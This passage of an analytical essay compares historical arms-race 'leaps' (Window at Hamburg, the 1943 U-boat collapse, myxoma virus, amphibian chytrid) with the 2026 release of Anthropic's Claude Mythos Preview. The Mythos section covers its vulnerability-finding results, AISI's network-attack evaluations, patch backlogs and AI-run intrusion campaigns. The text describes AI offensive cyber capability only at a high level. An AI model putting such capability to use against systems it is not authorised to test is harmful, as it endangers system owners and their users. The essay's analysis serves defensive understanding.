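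The German defenders recovered quickly because Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, was already testing an alternative. He had proposed sending single-seat fighters to the target, where pilots could see the bombers in the light of fires and searchlights. An official history published by the Government of Canada describes him trying out this method, called Wilde Sau or "wild boar", during the battle of the Ruhr. Window hardly affected it because it needed little help from radar.

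Herrmann's idea came from outside the group that ran the existing system. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Göring had authorised a full wing of these fighters before the Hamburg raids, while Kammhuber kept to close radar control and asked for more radar sets. The blog adds that Herrmann's pilots needed boldness because they flew among the bombers while German anti-aircraft guns were firing.

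Over the following months the Germans also developed Zahme Sau, or "tame boar", in which controllers guided fighters into the stream of bombers and left the pilots to find individual targets. Window could hide a single bomber, but hiding the position of several hundred was much harder. The Germans also learned to track the signals from the radar that the bombers used to map the ground. By early 1944 British losses had reached their highest level so far, and Harris had to withdraw about a third of his bombers from operations.

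The Hamburg case fits the argument best of the five. The defenders had specialised against the raids they knew, an inexpensive trick defeated them, and they recovered by using a method that had seemed unnecessary. Their recovery could not undo the deaths in Hamburg, but the damage to Germany's war effort in the meantime was limited. Webster and Frankland report that arms production rose rapidly during this period despite the bombing, and the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* concludes that both Harris and the German leaders greatly overestimated the bombing's effect on morale.

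### The U-boats' worst month

In the Battle of the Atlantic, German submarines (U-boats) attacked convoys of merchant ships, which Allied warships and aircraft defended. The attackers seemed to be winning in March 1943. *Black May (World War II)* counts 120 Allied ships lost worldwide that month, 82 of them in the Atlantic, against 12 U-boats. In mid-March, the convoys SC 122 and HX 229 together lost 22 ships, while the Germans lost one U-boat.

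Two months later the position had reversed. The turning point was convoy ONS 5, which about 30 U-boats attacked in late April and early May, sinking 13 ships but losing six of their own (Royal Navy, 2021). Between 9 and 23 May, according to a Weapons and Warfare article, U-boats found six more convoys but sank only six ships from them and lost 15 submarines. That was fewer than one ship sunk for each submarine lost, compared with 22 before.

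Counts of U-boats lost in the whole of May differ. The Royal Navy gives 34 sunk in the Atlantic, while the Weapons and Warfare article gives 40. *Chapter IV* of a US Navy report gives approximate figures and counts only U-boats lost while attacking convoys between America and Britain. Its count rose from 4 in March and 8 in April to 18 in May. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, pulled them out of the main convoy routes and later wrote, "We had lost the Battle of the Atlantic."

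More than one invention contributed to the change. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute lists several Allied improvements, including radar on escort ships, receivers that located U-boats from their radio signals, a launcher that threw explosives ahead of the ship, and more long-range aircraft. The Commonwealth War Graves Commission (CWGC, 2023) gives most of the credit to the new radar and to the Liberator, an aircraft that could reach the middle of the ocean.

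But the escorts of SC 122 already had the new radar and receivers in March, and the convoy still lost nine ships. *Numbers are Essential* argues that victory depended on having enough ships and aircraft, and points out that HX 229, which lost 13 ships, had only five escorts. Another U.S. Naval Institute article says that in March only a handful of 500 planned destroyer escorts were in service, and too few aircraft had the range to cover the whole crossing. The two explanations are compatible. The leap had been building for some time as better equipment accumulated, but that equipment could not have its full effect until there were enough ships and aircraft to carry it.

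The Allies also had some spare capacity. In March they had formed groups of warships that were not assigned to any one convoy and could hurry to whichever was in trouble. In a quiet week, a commander counting escorts might have thought these ships should be with the convoys.

Dönitz intended to return once his boats had better radar detectors, torpedoes that homed in on the sound of an escort, and heavier anti-aircraft guns. They did return, but never regained their earlier success. *Chapter III* of the US Navy report counts about 1,200 U-boats over the whole war, of which 782 were lost from all causes. Each loss could kill a crew of about 50, whereas the fox in the life-dinner principle misses a meal when it fails. Even with their lead, the Allies had to keep escorting merchant ships for as long as any U-boats remained at sea.

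### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

European settlers brought rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. The animals spread, and *The current status and future directions of myxoma virus* gives an estimate of three billion. In 1950 the authorities released myxoma virus to kill them. The virus causes only a small lump in the skin of its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti. The European rabbit had never encountered it, so the two had not been adapting to each other in an arms race.

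*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that the first strain of the virus killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected and spread through their whole range within five years. Rabbit numbers fell by more than 90%. Within two years, however, slightly milder strains were the most common, even though people kept releasing the original.

The milder strains spread because mosquitoes carry the virus from the sores of living rabbits. Suppose, for illustration, that a rabbit becomes infectious six days after infection. A strain that kills it on day 10 has four days to spread, while one that kills it on day 20 has fourteen, so the second strain reaches three and a half times as many mosquitoes.

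The milder strains that took over early on still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits, and *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* gives 70% to 95% for most of the weakened strains. Part of the weakening may come from one viral protein, which normally blocks a defence inside rabbit cells. *Insights into molecular mechanisms of poxvirus evolution and host range* describes a version from later Australian viruses that no longer blocks this defence, so the virus multiplies much less well in rabbit cells.

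Meanwhile, the surviving rabbits bred. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that rabbits were evolving resistance within two years of the release, and that fewer died of a standard strain after each yearly outbreak.

Researchers could measure each side's progress separately because they had a fixed standard for each. Frank Fenner, an Australian virologist, measured the virus's absolute capability by testing viruses from the wild on laboratory rabbits, which had not been through the epidemic. Researchers measured the rabbits' absolute capability by infecting wild rabbits with the original strain. By the 1990s, most wild rabbits recovered from this strain, which had once killed 998 in every 1,000.

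The virus also changed again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that its deadliness to laboratory rabbits stayed fairly steady until 1981, though it may have risen where wild rabbits were most resistant. By the early 1990s the virus was causing a noticeably different disease in laboratory rabbits. In wild rabbits of the time, the disease took longer to appear and caused swelling around the head, ears and eyelids, from which the virus could spread. The paper suggests that natural selection may have favoured viruses that spread well, whether or not they killed more rabbits.

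The rabbits recovered from the leap, but only by entering an arms race with the virus, which kills some of them in every outbreak. Their recovery also meant that the virus, once a very effective weapon for the farmers who had wanted it, gradually became much less effective.

### The frogs that did not come back

*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or *Bd*, is a fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. In a badly infected animal, the skin thickens, the body's salt balance fails and the heart stops. The fungus probably came from East Asia, and the trade in live amphibians, particularly farmed bullfrogs, spread it around the world. As with the rabbits, the disease was new to many of the species it reached.

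In Queensland, Australia, frogs began vanishing from undisturbed mountain streams in 1979. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* lists at least 14 species that disappeared or declined severely in three waves, the last between 1990 and 1995. Elsewhere, the golden toad died out, and the Panamanian golden frog no longer lives in the wild.

Biologists took nearly twenty years to find out what was killing the frogs. Few people had counted frogs before 1980, so biologists could not easily tell a disaster from an ordinary bad year. They acknowledged a worldwide decline at a congress in 1989, according to *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines*, but still argued about whether numbers were just fluctuating. By the time researchers described the fungus in 1998, from frogs that had died in Australia and Panama a few years earlier, all three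 waves in Queensland were over.

Knowing the cause did not make the disease curable in the wild. Keepers can rid captive frogs of the fungus fairly easily, but *Riders of a Modern-Day Ark* explains that nobody can realistically treat every wild frog or disinfect the streams. Conservationists have instead kept some species in captivity, but the disease can break out there too. *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program* describes one such outbreak.

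The usual estimate of the damage is that more than 500 amphibian species have declined and at least 90 are probably extinct. *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program* repeats these totals, but some researchers dispute them. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* says that perhaps 120 amphibian species have died out in recent decades, but that habitat loss, pollution and other causes make it uncertain how many were killed by disease.

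Many other species have recovered, at least partly. *Recovered frog populations coexist with endemic Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis despite load‐dependent mortality* describes populations that crashed and then grew back while the fungus was still present. The fungus may have become milder in some places, but the paper warns against assuming so, since heavily infected frogs can still die.

### The five cases side by side

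| Leap | The contest before | Time to an effective answer | Damage meanwhile | What restored balance | What it cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French siege guns, 1494 | Tall, thin walls against ladders | 37 years in Siena, longer in smaller towns | Cities open to bombardment during decades of war | Bastions | Expensive building and repairs, sieges lasting more than a year |
| Window, July 1943 | Radar-guided fighters against bombers | About five weeks for a partial answer, six months for a fuller one | Some 35,000 to 45,000 deaths in Hamburg | Fighters that relied less on ground radar | Dangerous flying for German pilots, higher British losses than before |
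| Allied convoy defence, May 1943 | U-boats sinking many ships for each boat lost | None that worked | 34 to 40 U-boats in a month | Nothing, and the U-boats withdrew | Continued escorts for Allied convoys |
| Myxoma virus, 1950 | None | First signs within two years, strong resistance by the 1990s | More than 90% of rabbits | Milder strains and resistant rabbits | Continuing deaths as the virus changed again |
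| *Bd*, declines from the 1970s | None in many places | Years or decades for some species, never for others | More than 500 species in decline, about 90 probably extinct | Partial recovery in some species | Continuing deaths from heavy infections |

The cases test different parts of the argument. The rabbits and many of the frogs had never been in a race with their attackers, so an earlier race can't have used up their reserves or specialised their defences. They show that leaps happen and do lasting damage, but they don't show whether hardening causes fragility. Window and the siege guns do support that claim, because in both cases a defence that suited the old attack failed against the new one. None of the five cases clearly shows that the race had used up the defender's reserves. Siena comes closest, but it was short of money for many reasons.

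### What separated recovery from permanent loss

The number of survivors mattered a great deal for the rabbits. If the virus had infected all three billion rabbits and killed 99.8% of them, six million would have been left to breed. A frog species that lives only in a few mountain streams would have far fewer survivors at the same death rate.

A large population is also more likely to include some resistant animals from the start. Suppose one animal in 10,000 carries a useful mutation. A population of three billion contains about 300,000 of them. A population of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of containing even one, so it will probably die out before it has a useful mutation that natural selection can spread. For a company or an army, the equivalent is having enough people and equipment left after the first attack to try something different.

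Window differed from the frog die-offs in how quickly people learned what was happening. German controllers knew within minutes that their radar had failed, and they could see the results of each new tactic the next morning. Biologists took nearly two decades to establish that the frogs had a new disease. Individual rabbits learned nothing, but rabbits breed several times a year, so natural selection had many chances to act while there were still plenty of them. U-boat crews also got quick feedback, but they learned from it that they needed weapons they did not yet have.

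The Germans recovered more quickly because they already had an answer in Herrmann's fighters, which he had been testing for months. But a defender who has an answer must also be able to put it in place everywhere before time runs out. Siena went without bastions for decades after architects knew how to build them, and a fungus that keepers can cure in captive frogs still kills wild ones. Influenza is easier because manufacturers already know how to make the vaccine and health services know how to distribute it.

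The diseases also differ in how much the attacker depends on the victim. Myxoma strains that killed rabbits too quickly spread less than milder ones, so natural selection made the virus less deadly. *Bd* infects so many species that it can persist in tolerant frogs while it wipes out their neighbours, so selection for strains that spare vulnerable frogs is weaker. *Prevalence and genetic diversity of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* adds that the outcome also depends on the frogs' immune responses, the mix of species, the local environment and the lineage of fungus. Most human attackers are like the fungus in depending little on any one victim. A burglar with thousands of possible victims, for example, has little reason to care whether one of them survives.

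Five cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most, but they do suggest that a defender can survive a serious weakness in one factor if it is strong in the others. The rabbits had no defence ready, but there were a great many of them. The Germans lost control of their radar in one night, but they could learn quickly and had an alternative to learn from.

### Why famous cases mislead

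These five cases are famous because something dramatic happened. Historians rarely write books about new weapons that made no difference, and a virus that reached a new host and then died out may leave no trace. Suppose 10 of every 100 leaps cause disasters and the other 90 come to nothing. If historians write about 9 of the disasters and 3 of the others, three-quarters of the leaps they describe will have caused disasters, although only one in ten of all leaps did.

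The bias can also run the other way. Victims that disappear completely may leave nobody to describe what happened, and any frogs that died out before biologists were counting them won't appear in a list of losses. Victims that recovered are easier to study, like the garter snakes and newts that researchers could still collect and test. So the cases give no reliable estimate of how often leaps cause disasters or how often defenders recover. They are better evidence of how recovery works after a serious leap.

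Researchers can test old museum specimens for the fungus *Bd*, so they can find cases that are normally missing from the historical record. *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians* reports that the fungus was in the United States by 1888 and Brazil by 1894, long before anyone noticed frogs disappearing. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* found that it was also in Costa Rica before the first recorded mass deaths there. It also notes that frogs in South Korea, Brazil and South Africa seem to live with the fungus without mass deaths, and that some lineages are less dangerous than the one behind the great declines.

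Researchers have found the fungus in more than 1,375 species. By the usual estimates, roughly a third of these species have declined and about one in fifteen is probably extinct. The real shares may differ, since some species vanished before anyone tested them. A biologist who had seen only the mountain streams of Queensland would probably have guessed much higher figures for both.

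## The test in progress: AI and software flaws in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could repair their software first. The months since then are the closest thing to a live test of the five premises, because one company decided who got a new capability first and other people have been counting flaws, patches and attacks.

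### Was Mythos a leap?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The second task was to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI had built. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

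The practice network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result shows that Mythos can take over a small, badly defended network once it is inside, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared the results with the earlier trend. AISI estimates the longest task that a model can complete four times in five, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off or a new pace. A newer version of Mythos finished The Last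 Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second network, based on industrial equipment, that no earlier model had finished.

These tests can't show how far above the trend the models were. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. A better model would get the same score, so AISI is building harder tests.

Other analysts disagree about the size of the jump. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, though most of these benchmarks test how well a model builds exploits rather than finds flaws. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* pooled evaluations including AISI's and got a median lead of only 0.75 months. The strongest benchmark evidence against a large jump is CyberGym, where Mythos scored 83.1% to GPT-5.5's 81.8% and was almost exactly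 on the trend line.

There is a similar dispute about general ability. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, describes the writer Ramez Naam's argument that Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, because Anthropic's earlier models were well behind OpenAI's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the comparison means much. In any case, an index of general ability could fail to show a jump in one skill.

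Whether Mythos was a leap in the sense used here depends on how fast defenders respond. Tuskira, a security company, estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a fix running inside companies, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. If it takes four months, defenders would have to improve 2.75 times as fast as attackers to close a seven-month gap in that time, but only about 1.2 times as fast to close a gap of 0.75 months. So Mythos was probably a leap if Epoch is right and an ordinary step if Point Estimate is.

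But all these tests measure what the model could do, and attackers didn't have it in April. At first, the jump in ability most affected the people who had to fix the flaws the model found.

### Thousands of flaws and hundreds of patches

In the first month, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

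Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Companies build much of their software on open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, but many of the people who maintain it are volunteers. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results as of 22 May. The model had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

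The counts for all severities are larger, and the two sets are easy to mix up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the all-severity counts to a security mailing list, with 1,596 flaws disclosed in 281 projects and 97 patched. Anthropic (2026) has since updated its dashboard to 2 November, adding flaws found by its other models.

| | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
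|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 14% | 6% | 12% |

By Tuskira's count, Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day in the first nine weeks and maintainers patched 1.5. From 22 May to 2 November, the figures work out at about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. Maintainers were patching twice as fast, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch still tripled over that period, from 1,499 to 4,458.

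Some of those 4,458 are not real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports straight to maintainers without outside checking, and it warns that these may include false alarms. There were also many duplicates, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that removing them made some of the November totals lower than October's.

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of the reports were newer than that. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count misses their patches. Many maintainers were also already overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down because a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

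By November, the 90-day allowance explained much less of the shortfall in patches. It had run out in August for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, yet maintainers had patched only 629 flaws in all. At most, then, they had patched 39% of what was reported by that date. Unannounced fixes, duplicates and false alarms may account for some of the rest, but overload probably accounts for much of it.

After the maintainer releases a patch, it also has to reach the other programs and companies that use the code. Help Net Security describes how a single flaw in ImageMagick, a program for handling pictures, can spread to at least 18 other packages. Companies commonly test a patch for two to six weeks before installing it, and longer for specialised equipment.

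### Why Firefox was faster

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a very different experience. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes its account in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found. The study of Firefox's history described earlier counted 1,630 flaws over ten years. At that rate, 271 flaws is about 20 months' worth, if the counting rules are similar.

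The jump from 22 to 271 is the best evidence that Mythos was better than its predecessor at finding flaws as well as exploiting them. It isn't conclusive, because Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Mozilla could move quickly because it owns the code and employs people who know it. It didn't have to write careful reports for outside volunteers and wait for them to find time. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security tool, which runs on a publicly available model, also moved quickly, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was mostly because they, too, were fixing their own code.

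In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says that the flaws are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. If so, Mythos made an existing kind of search much cheaper, so defenders can hope to find every flaw. Flaws remained in November, when Firefox 160 fixed almost 100 more. New code adds flaws and better models find old ones, so it will take several more releases to tell whether the number of flaws is falling.

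### What outsiders can check

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but called the data "fishy". Hardly any of the flaws had patches, and Anthropic was asking people to trust claims whose details it would not release. He also said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers replied that nobody could be sure of that either without the missing data. The Firefox figures suggest Mythos beat Anthropic's earlier model, but they don't compare it with other companies' models.

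Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for keeping unpatched flaws secret, because publishing the details would help attackers. As a partial solution, it keeps a public ledger where it posts a hash of the report on each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint, and it releases the report itself later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the report in the meantime. But while the report is still secret, nobody can tell from the hash whether the finding is real.

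Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared the ledger with the dashboard several times. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421. By November the ledger listed 217 and the dashboard showed 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419.

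Garrity also looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. So the May count of 6,202 high or critical candidates was almost certainly too high, which fits what the outside firms found.

The share of findings counted as real also depends on who judges them. By November the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. He decided that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as low severity. Both figures could be accurate, because Anthropic counts a finding as real if a firm can reproduce the bug, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Stenberg's figure is more relevant to volunteers deciding how to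 spend their time.

These criticisms cast doubt on how many serious flaws Anthropic has found, but much less on whether AI finds real flaws in large numbers. Garrity himself calls the tools valuable. The flaws Microsoft fixes in its monthly updates are easier for outsiders to count, and they averaged about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports more than 1,400 in October 2026, which Microsoft attributes largely to searches with AI. Microsoft fixed nearly another 1,100 in November.

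### What attackers did

Attackers were getting faster before Mythos appeared. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the median time from a flaw's publication to a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to less than ten hours in recent years, and that attackers exploit 28.3% of published flaws within 24 hours. Both figures are second-hand. The 28.3% is probably a share of the flaws that attackers do exploit. It can't be a share of all published flaws, because attackers are known to have exploited only a tiny fraction of them.

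Some attackers now leave much of the work to AI. Early in 2026, someone used AI-run tools to scan 2,516 FortiGate security devices in 106 countries and broke into more than 600, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The AI agents in the PaperCut campaign used flaws that had only recently become public, according to an earlier report that Cosandal and colleagues cite. In November, Google and its security firm Mandiant described at least one operation that no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

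A patch protects people who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts people who haven't installed it at greater risk. If software can automatically turn patches into attacks, a month with 1,400 fixes gives attackers 1,400 leads against anyone who is slow to update.

So far, few of these leads seem to have turned into attacks. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that far more flaws had become public in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but that the number attackers had exploited was not growing. Hackaday reports that the public catalogue gained roughly 95,000 flaws between January and mid-November. Only around 200 of them, or 0.2%, were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Microsoft's October and November updates each fixed just one flaw that attackers were known to be using when the update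 was released.

The wave of destructive attacks that many people feared in April had therefore not shown up in these records by late November. Each of the known AI-run campaigns broke into hundreds of systems, which is serious for the systems' owners but far from a catastrophe.

A list of exploited flaws doesn't measure damage, because one flaw used against hospitals could do more harm than a hundred others. Attackers can also go unnoticed for months. A suspected Chinese espionage group was using a flaw in VMware vCenter, a program for managing servers, from at least early September, more than two months before a fix. Figures for money lost take longer still. The FBI published its total for 2024 in April 2025, so a total for 2026 is unlikely before spring 2027.

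Murphy and Stone argued in 2025 that attackers already had more flaws than they could use and were mainly short of skilled people, which may explain the quiet. If they are right, thousands of extra flaws make little difference while people still have to choose the victims and carry out the attacks. Attacks would rise sharply only when AI took over those jobs too, so the operation Google described may be a more important warning than the record numbers of patches.

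### What the head start bought

The head start was short by some measures. By May, GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos in April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In October, *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) described a "cascade" of advances by others, including OpenAI and the developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't take it back from a criminal. These tests don't measure defenders' lead over criminals, which was probably longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI because companies can restrict who uses their most capable models.

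Mozilla and other large partners seem to have used the time well, but Anthropic's May update gave the number of flaws that partners had found but not the number they had fixed. The time was too short for open-source software. With three to five months between report and installed fix, even a flaw reported on 7 April would have stayed open in most companies until some time between July and September.

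Still, the alternatives look worse. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everybody in April, attackers could have searched the same code immediately, before anyone had written fixes. If it had kept the model and its findings to itself, other people would have found many of the same flaws anyway. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, say they have seen several cases where AI found a bug that another researcher then found independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

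This overlap helps defenders who fix flaws quickly, but it also makes a flaw waiting in a queue less secret than it seems. The longer Anthropic and the maintainers take, the more likely it is that someone else, possibly an attacker, will find it.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to around 200. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. The selection still made sense, because most of those chosen write software or run services that many others depend on. For example, one patch from Microsoft can protect millions of computers whose owners have no contact with Anthropic.

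It protects them only if somebody installs it, though, and many small organisations are slow to do so. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, just 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, a second check when someone logs in. Part of the harm from a break-in falls on customers whose data the thieves take, so a company has less reason to pay for prevention. Murphy and Stone warn that copying today's best defenders won't be enough for such companies, because faster attackers will require faster repairs than those defenders make now.

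Volunteer maintainers got much less help than the partners did. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic promised partners $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and partners can use them to write patches as well as find flaws. Even so, most of the support went to organisations that already had security teams. In October, Anthropic began letting maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. This avoids the shortage of reviewers but adds work for maintainers, who were already short of time.

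Larger businesses have begun to adapt. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach that about 80% of his early conversations with clients after the Mythos announcement were about patching faster. By October about 80% were about rethinking their approach, for example by working out which flaws an attacker could reach. Tuskira gives an example in which a critical flaw seems to affect 1,200 servers, but only three of them are open to the public, use the faulty feature and have no other protection, so the company can fix those three first. But AI can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, according to another of Alspach's sources, so the flaws a company leaves for later aren't necessarily harmless. Accenture and Tuskira both sell this kind of help, so they have an interest in persuading companies they need it.

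### The five premises so far

**Each side must keep putting in effort.** Defenders have had to do more work. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle switched from quarterly to monthly security updates. The US standards agency NIST analysed more than 42,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2025, but it has since stopped trying to analyse them all and now gives priority to the most important. Hurrying also carries risks. In April a Windows update could make some servers restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix. It is too early to say whether this work has improved defenders' position or only maintained it.

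The evidence that pressure hardens systems is good where the people who find the flaws can also fix them, as at Mozilla. It is weaker for open-source projects, where most of the reported flaws still have no known patch. Much of the pressure in 2026 has come from people looking for flaws to fix. Defenders fixed thousands of flaws that no attacker is known to have used, because they expected attackers to have similar tools soon.

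**Hardening is narrow and uses up spare capacity.** Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, whose developers are known for their care. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, that more than five million automated tests had missed. Both projects had become strong against existing search methods, but a new kind of searcher still found flaws.

Maintainers were also short of time. Before the better reports arrived, curl had already received so many worthless AI-written ones that it closed its bug bounty program. This is a fairly clear case of the arms race using up defenders' time just before they needed it, although volunteers rarely had much to spare.

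**Attackers sometimes leap.** It is unclear whether Mythos was a leap, because estimates of its lead range from three weeks to seven months. The sudden increase in maintainers' work clearly was one, because they could not match it within their normal response time. No equally sudden increase in successful attacks has appeared.

**Damage accumulates until defences catch up.** The 2026 evidence is weakest on this point. Up to 4,458 reported flaws in open-source software still had no known patch at the start of November, but little damage has been recorded, perhaps partly because the details of most of these flaws are still secret. The details become public as the disclosure periods end, which could be before some of the flaws are fixed. If the share of published flaws known to have been attacked stays near 0.2% after that, the fears of April will look exaggerated. If it rises, organisations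 that are slow to update will probably suffer first.
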